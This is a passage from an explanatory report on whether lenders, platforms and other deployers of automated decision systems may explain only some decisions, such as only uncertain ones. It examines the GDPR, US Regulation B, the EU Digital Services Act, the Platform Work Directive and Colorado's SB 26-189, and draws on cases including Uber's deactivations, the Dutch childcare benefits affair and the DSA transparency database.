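Explaining decisions only when the model is certain is hard to reconcile with these rights. A lender can't refuse an applicant's request for an explanation on the grounds that the model was too uncertain. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU allowed a company to withhold trade secrets and other people's data, subject to the decision of an authority or court. It made no exception for uncertainty and rejected complexity as an excuse.

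No ruling or scholarly work discussed here treats uncertainty as a reason to refuse an explanation. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) write that the GDPR arguably entitles people to know how uncertain the decision about them was, because uncertainty gives them a reason to contest it. They also think companies should be especially willing to consider further evidence when uncertainty is high.

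Zhu and colleagues would instead give a notice that the model lacks training for this kind of case. That could only be part of an answer, because it leaves out which data the lender used and how they led to a refusal. If a SHAP explanation is too unstable to trust, the lender can use another method or explain which parts are unreliable, because the law requires an intelligible account of the decision and doesn't prescribe SHAP.

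The lender could also pass uncertain cases to a loan officer. If the officer really makes the decision, the GDPR right may no longer apply. The Consumer Credit Directive would still require the lender to explain a decision about a consumer loan, because automated processing was involved.

An explain-when-uncertain rule causes less difficulty. The lender can use the rule to choose which 5,000 explanations to prepare in advance, as long as it also answers requests from the other 95,000 applicants.

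### Whether the usual explanations are good enough

A lender could answer every request with a SHAP or LIME explanation and still leave applicants unable to contest their refusals. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish contesting a decision from recourse, which means changing one's circumstances to get a better result next time. Telling an applicant what income would have secured the loan helps with recourse, but it assumes that the refusal was right.

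To define when a refusal is wrong, they start with the true probability *p(x)* that someone with features *x* would repay, and the lowest probability *τ* that the lender accepts. The correct decision on those features is

$$d(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p(x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where 1 means approval. The lender doesn't know *p*, so it uses its model's estimate $\hat{p}$ and the data on file, $\tilde{x}$, which may contain mistakes. Its actual decision is

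$$\hat{d}(\tilde{x}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An applicant can contest the refusal if the two decisions differ. Explanation methods such as LIME and counterfactuals don't show whether the decisions differ, because these methods only describe how the estimate changes when the inputs change.

Suppose the lender requires a repayment probability above 0.80, and its model gives an applicant 0.55 for a £10,000 loan and 0.60 for a £12,000 loan. The applicant objects that borrowing more shouldn't make repayment more likely, so one of the estimates must be wrong. The applicant is probably right. But if the true probabilities are 0.55 and 0.50, only the estimate for the larger loan is wrong, and the lender was right to refuse the smaller one. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that these explanations can reveal an error somewhere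 near the applicant's case but can't show that the decision was wrong.

They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify overturning a decision:

- Equally good models disagree about the applicant.
- The lender's data about the applicant are wrong, and correcting them would change the decision.
- The lender left out something important, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.

The first kind fits poorly with an explain-when-certain rule. If the four models that split over applicant B are equally good, their disagreement is B's best argument against a refusal, but under the rule B would get no explanation because of it.

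The second kind may not need an explanation method. The GDPR separately entitles people to a copy of their data, and an applicant who has never missed a payment could find one recorded there by mistake, without any extra model runs. A feature attribution would still help by showing which of 40 entries to check first.

Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals could be expensive, because a lender would have to train several models, let applicants test alternative inputs, and read the extra evidence they send. They respond that a company that can't support a challenge to a decision perhaps shouldn't automate it. They did not analyse SHAP in the same detail, but they expect the conclusion to hold for other explanation methods.

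Górski objects that technical explanations are the wrong kind of answer for consumers. People expect a judge to justify a ruling by giving the facts, the relevant rules, and an argument connecting them, not by describing the activity of their neurons. Górski thinks a lender should provide the same, and calls technically correct explanations that people can't use a "regulatory fiction". European data protection guidelines similarly tell companies to explain what kinds of data they used, why those data are relevant, how they built the profile, and how they used it in the decision.

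This would make explanations easier to read, but a justification can be persuasive without describing what the model did, which is how the bouncer deceives people. The CJEU's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" limits how far a lender can rely on such justifications. A loan officer could write the justification, but someone would have to check it against the model, perhaps using the same SHAP values that the applicant never sees.

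Other scholars disagree about how serious the gap is. *An Uninterpretable Right* argues that explanation rights are "reassuring but ultimately misleading", because legal and machine reasoning are too different. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) treats compliance as a matter of degree and ranks explanation methods by how well their properties match the AI Act's requirements. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that counterfactuals can be more useful for contesting decisions if people also get procedural support.

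### The burden on the person who asks

Even a perfect explanation helps only the people who ask for it. In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) warned that a right to an explanation could create a "transparency fallacy", in which people seem to have control but lack the time, money or expertise to use it. They put more hope in outside certification and in duties on companies, such as assessing a system's risks before using it.

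Selective explanation makes this objection stronger. If the lender's model wrongly refuses 950 people because of their postcode and 3 percent of them ask why, about 28 receive an explanation and the other 922 don't. Each of the 28 sees only their own explanation, which may list the postcode among several ordinary reasons. The people who ask may also be unrepresentative, since those who already expected a refusal or don't read the language well are probably less likely to write to the lender.

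One person's request can still change the rules for other people. CK's request, in a dispute over a contract worth €10 a month, led to a ruling that binds courts throughout the EU. The ruling came more than five years after an Austrian court first decided in her favour.

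## Laws that require reasons for every adverse decision

Some laws require a company that decides against someone to send them reasons, or at least tell them how to get reasons, without being asked. None of these duties depends on how certain the model was.

### What US lenders owe

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other traits. It also requires them to explain adverse actions, under a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule called Regulation B.

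The definition of adverse action in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) covers more than refusals. A lender takes adverse action if it won't lend substantially the amount requested, or won't lend on substantially the terms requested, unless the applicant accepts its offer of a smaller loan. Closing an account or worsening its terms also counts, unless the lender does the same to all or nearly all accounts of that class. The CFPB also excludes closing an account that is currently in default and most refusals of a single purchase at the till.

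The notice rule itself is in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. The lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the decision is adverse, the notice must do one of two things:

- give the specific reasons
- tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for the reasons, which the lender must then supply within 30 days.

The second option is close to an on-demand explanation, except that the lender has to tell every refused applicant that they can ask for reasons. For businesses with revenues above $1 million, the lender has to give reasons only if the business asks in writing.

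The lender must give its principal reasons. It can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The regulation sets no number of reasons, but the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason because it looks odd, so if the age of the applicant's car counted heavily against them, the notice must include it.

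Under the rule, the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so it can simply give "length of residence" as a reason. The applicant may guess that they moved too recently, but the lender doesn't have to confirm this or say how long a residence would have been enough.

### Finding the principal reasons

The commentary accepts two methods of choosing reasons from a credit score. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and report the factors where the applicant falls furthest below it. One method uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants. An invented scorecard shows that the choice of average can change which reasons are reported.

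| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 55 | 15 | 70 | 30 |
| Income | 30 | 50 | 20 | 52 | 22 |
| Existing debts | 25 | 42 | 17 | 40 | 15 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 12 | 2 | 15 | 5 |

A lender that gives two reasons would name income and debts under the first method, and payment history and income under the second. Both notices would be lawful, which leaves some room for the cherry-picking that Hinns and colleagues describe, unless the lender commits to one method in advance.

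Neither method needs thousands of model runs. A scorecard adds up separate points for each factor, and for a model like that the SHAP value (with missing inputs filled from the whole pool of applicants) is

$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - \bar{g}_i$$

where *g<sub>i</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the applicant's points on factor *i* and *ḡ<sub>i</sub>* is the average over all applicants. This is the last column of the table with the sign reversed. A lender that uses a scorecard can therefore find the reasons for every refusal by subtraction, and has no computing cost to save.

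Identifying the reasons for an adverse decision is harder when a model's inputs interact, because no factor has its own points. The commentary allows any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but such a model has no scorecard to compare the results with.

Explanation methods can also disagree about which factors mattered. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (Uddin and Aziz, 2026) tested SHAP on several models trained on 590,540 online payments. For XGBoost, the ranking of features hardly changed across 30 resamplings of the data, with an agreement score of 0.99 out of 1. For a neural network designed for sequences, the score was 0.50, and the five features that SHAP ranked highest did little better than random ones in a test of faithfulness. Two versions of SHAP also ranked that network's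 features differently, with a correlation of 0.49. These models detect fraud rather than score credit, but a lender that used such a network could send every refused applicant a list of reasons and get many of the reasons wrong.

### The circulars on complex models

The CFPB twice published its view of what these rules mean for machine learning. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when their models are too complex for them to identify those reasons.

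The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) explained that a lender could not just choose the closest item from the checklist of common reasons in the bureau's sample forms if the real reason was something else. If a model rejected an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate explanation. If it cut a credit limit because of where someone shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop.

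Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among the 67 documents the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. According to the bureau's notice, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but the bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, believes lawyers can still use them in court.

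The withdrawal did not change Regulation B, which both circulars interpreted, and the 2023 circular stated that such circulars impose no legal requirements on companies. The regulation has no exception for complex models, and its commentary still requires the reasons lenders give to describe the factors "actually considered or scored". However, lenders have lost the circulars' worked examples, and the regulator is less likely to enforce the requirement.

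A change to Regulation B in April 2026 may matter more to the people who receive these notices. According to the CFPB's *Regulations and policy*, the amended regulation states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, which is liability for a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more than others. The bureau mentions no change to adverse-action notices in its summary, so an applicant could still learn that their postcode was a principal reason for a refusal. But on the bureau's reading, showing that the use of postcodes mostly harms one ethnic group would no longer be enough for a claim under the Act.

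### Removed posts and suspended accounts

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which include social networks, marketplaces and app stores. A service must give the user a statement of reasons when it imposes a restriction because it considers the user's content illegal or against its terms. Restrictions include removing a post, showing it to fewer people, stopping payments for it, and suspending the account.

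The statement has to set out:

- what the restriction is, where it applies and for how long
- the facts behind it, and whether someone reported the content
- whether automated tools found the content or took the decision
- the law or contract term that the service relies on, and why the content breaches it
- how the user can challenge the decision.

The user must get the statement by the time the restriction starts, so a service that removes posts within seconds can't take a month to work out its reasons, as a lender can. But Article 17 doesn't require the service to say which features drove the model's score. A moderation system that assigns each post to a specific rule can fill in much of the statement from that label, though it must still give the facts of the case. Running SHAP on the text would add a list of influential words, which might help a user understand a mistake but would not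 supply a missing legal ground.

The service doesn't have to give reasons if it has no electronic contact details for the user, or if the content is deceptive commercial material posted in high volume. A platform can therefore delete a bot network's spam without writing thousands of statements, but it still has to give reasons for removing an ordinary user's post, even if its classifier was 99 percent sure.

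### Platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who get work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, whether or not they are employees. They can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and the platform must give it without undue delay. For the most serious decisions, the platform must provide written reasons without being asked, no later than the day the decision takes effect. These include restricting, suspending or closing a worker's account, refusing to pay for work, and decisions about contractual status.

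The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply in writing with reasons. The directive also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. A model can recommend suspending a courier, but a person must decide, however high the model's confidence score. That person needs some account of why the model recommended the suspension, so the platform may need the explanation before the decision is made.

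Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive binds states, so people generally can't enforce one directly against a private company. A courier in a country that missed the deadline may have to rely on the GDPR in the meantime.

### Colorado's replacement for its AI Act

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces it and applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers lending, housing, jobs, education, insurance, health care and essential public services, with special rules for some insurers and health-care providers.

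The duty arises when automated technology "materially influences" a decision with an adverse outcome, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that this is much broader than California's test, under which the technology must substantially replace human judgement. A Colorado lender can't avoid the duty by having a loan officer approve the model's recommendation.

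Adverse outcomes also include some approvals. If a lender offers someone materially worse terms than it offers similar people, and this is likely to limit their access to credit, it must send them a notice. A system that selects only refused applications would miss these approvals. To find them, the lender has to compare each offer with offers to similar applicants.

Within 30 days, the person must get a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it, and an explanation of their rights. They must also get instructions for requesting more information, such as the system's name and version and the kinds of personal data it used. The 2024 law would have required the principal reasons for the decision, but the bill doesn't. A notice might therefore correctly state that a scoring model contributed to the refusal without explaining why the applicant's score was low.

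Under the bill, a person who gets an adverse outcome can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". For the review to count as meaningful, the reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, not default to the system's output, and be able to find out the principal factors behind that output. The lender may therefore have to produce a feature attribution of an individual decision for the reviewer that it never has to show the applicant.

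Only the state's attorney general can enforce the bill, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, based on an extra two-fifths of a full-time post. By 1 January 2027, the attorney general must adopt rules on what notices contain, which could require more detail.

| Law | Trigger | What the person gets without asking | Deadline |
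|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Refusal of credit, a closed account or worse terms | Principal reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them | 30 days after a completed application |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Restriction of content, payments or an account as illegal or against the terms | The facts, the legal or contractual ground, the use of automation, and ways to challenge it | When the restriction starts |
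| Platform Work Directive | A restricted or closed account, refused pay, or a similar decision | Written reasons | The day the decision takes effect |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | An adverse outcome that automated technology materially influenced | A description of the decision, the technology's role and the person's rights | 30 days after the decision |

### A confident refusal under these rules

If a lender confidently refuses a US applicant because of their postcode, as in the earlier example, a system that explains only uncertain decisions computes no explanation.

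The lender breaks Regulation B if it then sends a letter that mentions only a low score. It must send the principal reasons or notice of the applicant's right to them, and it must name the postcode if that was a principal reason, which the applicant might never have suspected. The applicant would still not learn about the postcode if it ranked sixth and the lender listed only four reasons.

In Colorado, the lender must also describe the model's role. The bill lets the lender include this description in the same letter, and accepts a federal credit notice only if it also meets the state's requirements. If a platform had instead suspended a courier's account based on a model's output with the same confidence, the EU directive would require a human to make the decision and the platform to give written reasons that day.

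Explaining only the decisions the model is certain about would also fail, because uncertain refusals would go unexplained. Regulation B doesn't let a lender replace the reasons with a warning that the model had too little data. The commentary rules out even "incomplete application" as a reason if the lender had enough information to decide. Passing doubtful cases to a loan officer doesn't remove the duty to give reasons either. If an officer refuses an application that scored in what the commentary calls a "gray band", the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's assessment.

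The lender can still save a lot of computation. Suppose it refuses 30,000 of its 100,000 applicants, and 4,000 of those refusals are among its 5,000 most uncertain decisions. The explain-when-uncertain rule takes 30 million model runs, leaves 26,000 refused applicants without reasons, and produces 1,000 explanations for approvals that need none. Under Regulation B, a lender can notify someone of an approval by handing over the money or the card.

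Explaining all 30,000 refusals would take 150 million runs, 70 percent fewer than explaining every decision. If the lender instead told refused applicants that they had a right to ask for reasons, and 3 percent asked, it would need 900 explanations and 4.5 million runs. This complies with Regulation B and takes less than a sixth of the runs the uncertainty rule does. It would take more runs than that rule only if more than a fifth of refused applicants asked. But it puts the burden back on applicants, who have only 60 days to ask.

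A lender can explain some refusals without any model runs. If it automatically refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy, the bankruptcy is the reason it has to give.

### Mistakes in the person's favour

These laws leave mistaken approvals unexplained, just as Tolay's policy of explaining only predicted attacks leaves missed attacks unexplained. Someone who gets a loan they can't repay receives no notice and has little reason to ask for one. In fraud detection, this approach can leave many errors unexplained.

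In tests by Uddin and Aziz, the model that found the most fraud caught 52.4 percent of the 4,133 frauds among 118,108 payments, and 70.6 percent of the payments it flagged were fraudulent. It therefore flagged about 3,070 payments, including some 900 false alarms, and missed about 1,970 frauds. A bank that explained every flagged payment and no others would explain all the false alarms but none of the missed frauds, which made up more than two-thirds of the errors. About one in 58 unflagged payments was fraudulent, so a random sample of 174 of them would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one fraud.

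The victim of a missed fraud may well complain once the charge appears on a statement, but none of the notice duties above requires the bank to explain why its model let the payment through. Colorado's bill excludes fraud prevention from the decisions it covers. The Digital Services Act requires a little more of online platforms. If someone reports a post and the platform leaves it up, the platform has to tell that person its decision and how to challenge it, but it doesn't have to notify anyone about leaving up a post that nobody reported.

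Some duties in the EU's AI Act apply whether or not a decision is adverse. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output and override it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to monitor them, keep the logs and assign competent people to oversee them.

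These duties cover approvals as well as refusals, but large gaps will remain even after the postponement to December 2027 ends. The list of high-risk systems expressly excludes those that detect financial fraud. Credit scoring is on the list, but no article requires a lender to review or explain a share of its approvals, and the power to override a decision is of little use if nobody looks at the decision. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for lending. A borrower may default two years after the model approved them, and a lender that kept logs only for the minimum period would have already deleted the ones it needed to investigate.

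In 2011, US banking supervisors issued guidance on model risk, which the Federal Reserve published as SR 11-7 and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency as Bulletin 2011-12. They told banks to test their models before use, monitor them afterwards, and compare predictions with what happened. The guidance dealt with the soundness of the whole model and didn't require an explanation of each decision, so Uddin and Aziz overstate it when they write that a model that can't explain why it flagged a transaction is "not deployable" under such rules. Supervisors can revise guidance without new legislation, as the CFPB's circulars show, so a bank has to check which version is in force.

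Adverse-action notices don't cover wrongly favourable decisions, but a bank can find these errors by checking which approved borrowers defaulted and which payments turned out to be fraudulent. It can't identify refused applicants who would have repaid this way, so the notice is their main protection. If the bank has kept its data and model versions, it can explain the wrongly favourable decisions once it discovers them. Explaining the 1,970 missed frauds at 5,000 model runs each would take just under 10 million runs, compared with about 590 million to explain every payment in advance.

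## What has been observed in deployed systems

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of selective explanation in a working system. The available evidence is regulators' findings about organisations that explained little, some complaint figures, and a very large European database of the reasons platforms give for restricting users. Unlike most of the experiments, these records describe decisions with real consequences, but nobody designed them to compare explanation rules.

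### Uber's automated deactivations

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board summarizes the case in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. When Uber's software flagged possible fraud or customer ratings that were too low, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

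The AP found that these decisions were fully automated, in breach of the GDPR, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's account of the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has stopped the violations, according to the Board's summary, and has appealed. No court has given a final ruling.

In its finding about information, the summary cites Article 13 of the GDPR, which covers what a company must tell people when it collects their data. It doesn't cite Article 15, under which someone can ask about a decision afterwards, so it contains no finding on whether each deactivated driver should have received an explanation of their own case.

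Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also said that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The Dutch regulator (AP) has published no count of its own, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

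Without a count of drivers and of mistaken deactivations, we can't tell from this case how many errors an explanation would have corrected. Uber's systems flagged drivers who seemed to take unnecessary detours to inflate the fare. If Uber had given that reason, a driver who had gone around a closed road could have explained the detour. The case does show that outside scrutiny can be slow. The complaint, on behalf of 171 French drivers, reached the French regulator in 2020, six years before the fine.

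### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications for risk, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials got no information about why an application had scored highly. Many parents never learned what they had supposedly done wrong either. The authority demanded large repayments from tens of thousands of them, often over small mistakes.

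The Dutch data protection authority (AP) reported in 2020 that one of the indicators in the tax authority's model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. It found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020) that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned a month later.

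The tax authority could have found this fault without explaining individual decisions, because anyone with access to the model's list of inputs could have seen nationality on it. A feature attribution might also have alerted an official that nationality had raised an applicant's score. Such explanations matter more when a model has learned to use a stand-in for nationality, such as a postcode, that looks harmless on a list of inputs.

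The affair is also weak evidence about how much harm explanations would have prevented. Much of the harm came from fraud investigations that did not begin with the risk score, and from rules that required full repayment after a minor error. Those rules would still have applied to parents who received a complete explanation of their score.

In advice to the government, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that agencies may use automated risk selection without a specific law if they examine the risk of discrimination beforehand, repeat that examination periodically, and have a person meaningfully assess the selected cases. An official who doesn't know why the model selected a case will find it hard to meet the last condition.

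### How many people ask for an explanation

On-demand explanation saves computation only if few people ask, and there seems to be no good public count of how many do. Regulators count complaints, which mostly leave out requests that organisations answered properly. The law firm Linklaters reports that the AP received more than 13,500 complaints and tips in 2025, and that most of the complaints concerned GDPR rights such as seeing or deleting one's data. That total doesn't show how many involved requests to explain an automated decision.

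People can also make few requests because asking is difficult. The chairman of the Dutch data protection authority (AP) said that many organisations respond poorly when people try to use their rights, according to DutchNews.nl's *Privacy complaints to Dutch watchdog jump 75% in a year* (2026). For example, the AP had earlier fined Uber €10 million, partly for making it unnecessarily complicated for drivers to see their own data (Digital Watch, *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations*).

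The closest figure to a rate of unexplained decisions comes from a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents that the Dutch data protection authority (AP) commissioned, described in PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026). Nineteen percent, or about 280 people, said an organisation had once made an adverse decision about them and been unable to explain why. Of those, 44 percent complained to the organisation, 5 percent contacted the AP, and 39 percent didn't complain. Among those who didn't complain, 31 percent didn't know they could and 27 percent didn't know where or how.

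These figures are probably too high to use as a request rate. People remember the decisions that angered them, and those who know that an organisation couldn't explain a decision have often already asked for an explanation. Only 15 percent of the people invited completed the survey, and they belonged to a citizens' panel, so they may be more willing than most to speak up. The question also covered decisions made by people.

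The earlier examples assumed that 3 percent of the 30,000 refused applicants would ask for reasons, which meant 900 explanations. If 44 percent asked, the lender would need 13,200 explanations and 66 million runs, more than twice as many as under the explain-when-uncertain rule. No published figure shows which percentage is closer to the actual request rate.

People also can't ask about a decision they don't notice. The survey described someone who had waited years for social housing and was never invited to a viewing, while others were. Only 36 percent of respondents thought an algorithm was a probable cause. The scenario came from a real case, in which a man found out through a data request that software had miscalculated his income and excluded him at the first stage. Cases like this become known only when somebody asks, so they don't indicate how many others went unnoticed.

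There also seems to be no public figure for how often professionals such as loan officers or doctors open optional explanations, though companies that sell decision software could log this. The rate can't be estimated from the experiments described earlier, because participants rarely asked for more information in the face-matching task but usually did in the fact-checking task. A useful log would also need to record which decisions later proved wrong, because an overall rate doesn't show whether staff open the explanations for those decisions.

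### Billions of statements of reasons

Content moderation is the best-documented case of a duty to explain every adverse decision. Online platforms covered by the EU's Digital Services Act must send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. In early September 2026, the database's overview page listed 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. According to the same page, 43 percent of the decisions were fully automated.

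The 43 percent depends on how platforms fill in a form, which some do inconsistently. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares 630 million statements that eight large social networks submitted in the second half of 2025 with the networks' own published reports. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as non-automated, although it often acted almost instantly.

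The database isn't a complete record of decisions either. The next table compares the two sources' counts of how many times each network enforced its terms on its own initiative.

| Network | Actions in the database | Actions in the network's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
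| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |

Some of these gaps come from labelling. Snapchat attributed 1.76 million actions to user notices in its statements, but 2,961 in its report. Others may involve spam, for which platforms often don't have to provide a statement. Delays add to the problem. X submitted nothing on 52 days of the half-year, and its median statement arrived 31 days after the decision. When a record is missing, the user may still have received reasons, since the platform sends those separately, but outsiders can't check them without the record.

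### What the statements contain

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. Platforms based 99.8 percent of the decisions on their own terms of service and 0.2 percent on the law. Platforms must give the facts and circumstances behind each decision in a field that allows thousands of characters, but the largest contributors mostly filled it with standard text.

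| Platform | Facts and circumstances | Rule the platform relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping | One standard text in 99.5% of statements | Varied: 37% cite a promotional overlay on an image |
| TikTok | One standard sentence in 98.5% of statements | Varied: 33% cite harassment and bullying, 26% just "Community Guidelines" |
| Facebook | Two standard sentences, one for content and one for accounts | The same section of its terms every time |

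TikTok's sentence says only that the decision followed an investigation the company began on its own initiative. Facebook's says that the content or account violated its terms. Neither tells the user which part of a post caused the problem, so the user has little to base an appeal on. An earlier study of the first 100 days, *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), excluded the free-text fields because they were uninformative for its questions.

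The column on rules is more encouraging. A seller who learns that Google Shopping disabled a listing because of a promotional overlay can remove the overlay. The entropy formula used earlier for uncertainty gives a rough measure of how much each platform's stated rules vary. Facebook's stated rule has an entropy of 0 bits because it never changes. Google Shopping's has at least 2.4 bits, about the same as a choice among five equally common reasons. Entropy measures only variety, so a platform could score well by giving varied but false reasons.

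Researchers disagree about how useful the database is. *Trading nuance for scale*, which draws on 439 million statements, concludes that it is a useful tool for researchers and civil society despite its shortcomings. *Big data, small answers* (Groesch, Birrer and colleagues, 2025) finds that the database falls short of its regulatory objectives. The two papers are partly judging different things. Millions of short labels can show a researcher how often TikTok removes posts for harassment, but they leave out the detail that a user with one removed post needs.

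All these studies also lack the moderated content, which the database excludes for privacy reasons. A sentence that seems vague without the post it refers to may be clear enough to someone looking at that post. Users were not asked in any of the studies whether they understood their statements.

### Whether explaining everything produces stock phrases

The duty to explain every restriction has coincided with stock phrases, and the volume of decisions is an obvious reason. Nobody could write 21 million individual explanations a day. Using a method such as SHAP, at 5,000 model runs per decision, would take more than 100 billion runs a day, although the law doesn't require such a method.

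Volume can't be the whole reason, because AliExpress gave detailed explanations for 173,292 decisions about illegal content in the ten days that Kaushal and colleagues studied, or about 17,000 a day. One message told a seller that the brand name on a product was wrong. Marketplace rules may be easier to explain. A system that checks for a wrong brand name or a promotional overlay can report which one it found, while a classifier that scores a post for hatefulness returns only a number.

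The form may encourage vagueness. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that platforms must choose one of 17 categories for each decision, including "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". The options under this category include nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with more specific categories. Since almost any prohibited post also violates the platform's terms, this category is nearly always accurate. It was the most reported category on the Commission's page in September 2026.

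Ranucci and colleagues also used a language model to match the categories to 447 policy documents from 31 services, and it chose the catch-all for 21 percent of its matches. They acknowledge that this evidence is weak. When one of them labelled 75 passages by hand, only 30 percent of the model's specific matches agreed with the hand labels. However, the overlap in the form is visible without any model. They recommend different categories for different kinds of service and more compulsory fields.

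None of these studies covers a platform that was allowed to give reasons for only some of its restrictions, so they can't show whether platforms would explain better if they explained fewer decisions. Sending a stock phrase also takes almost no computation or staff time, so sending fewer would free up very little for better explanations.

A more promising approach would be to give everyone a short reason and reserve detailed explanations for people who appeal. Users filed 165 million appeals with platforms in the law's first two years, or about 226,000 a day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* (2026). If platforms made 13 to 21 million restrictions a day throughout that period, the rates in the 2023 and 2026 data, users appealed roughly 1 to 2 percent of them. This estimate is crude because the periods don't match and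 people can also appeal when a platform refuses to remove something they reported.

Platforms reversed their decision in 30 percent of those appeals, about 50 million in all. Independent dispute bodies, which hear some cases that users take further, overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Neither figure is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people appeal when they think they have a case. Some users who received only a stock phrase as an explanation may also have had a good case without realising it.

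Davy argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that counts of removals and appeals can't show whether moderation is accurate. The platforms' reports now include some accuracy figures, and Trujillo and colleagues found that most are close to perfect. Facebook's recall was only 0.52, which would mean that its automated moderation missed nearly half of what it should have caught. Facebook issues no statement of reasons for the content it misses, even if it explains every removal.

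### Checking a sample

An organisation can also review every decision at first and only a sample later. Suppose a clinic lets an AI prescribe skin creams. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

This is a review of the AI's decisions rather than an explanation of them. The physician can judge whether a cream suits the patient without knowing why the AI chose it, and could therefore approve a suitable prescription that the AI had chosen for a bad reason.

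The first two stages still have an advantage over an uncertainty rule because they include the decisions the AI makes confidently. If a mistake affects 1 patient in 100, a physician who always recognises it has a 63 percent chance of catching it within the first 100 patients and a 99 percent chance within the first 500. If it affects 1 in 1,000, the chance within the first 500 is only 39 percent, so finding it would probably depend on the weekly samples.

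The AP's *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) recommends random sampling as a check on systems that profile and select people. As the childcare affair suggests, an agency that checks only high-scoring applications will find mistakes only among those applicants, and each mistake can look like proof that the model works. Checking some randomly chosen applications as well would show how often other applicants make the same mistakes.

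### Uncertainty triggers in use

There appears to be no documented case of a deployed system using a model's uncertainty to decide which decisions to explain. The tests described earlier used stored datasets. Working systems do send doubtful cases to people, but that determines who makes the decision, not whether it gets explained. Uber's software also singled people out, but to close their accounts, and the Dutch risk model did so to check their claims. A company could be using an uncertainty trigger for explanations without having published anything about it.
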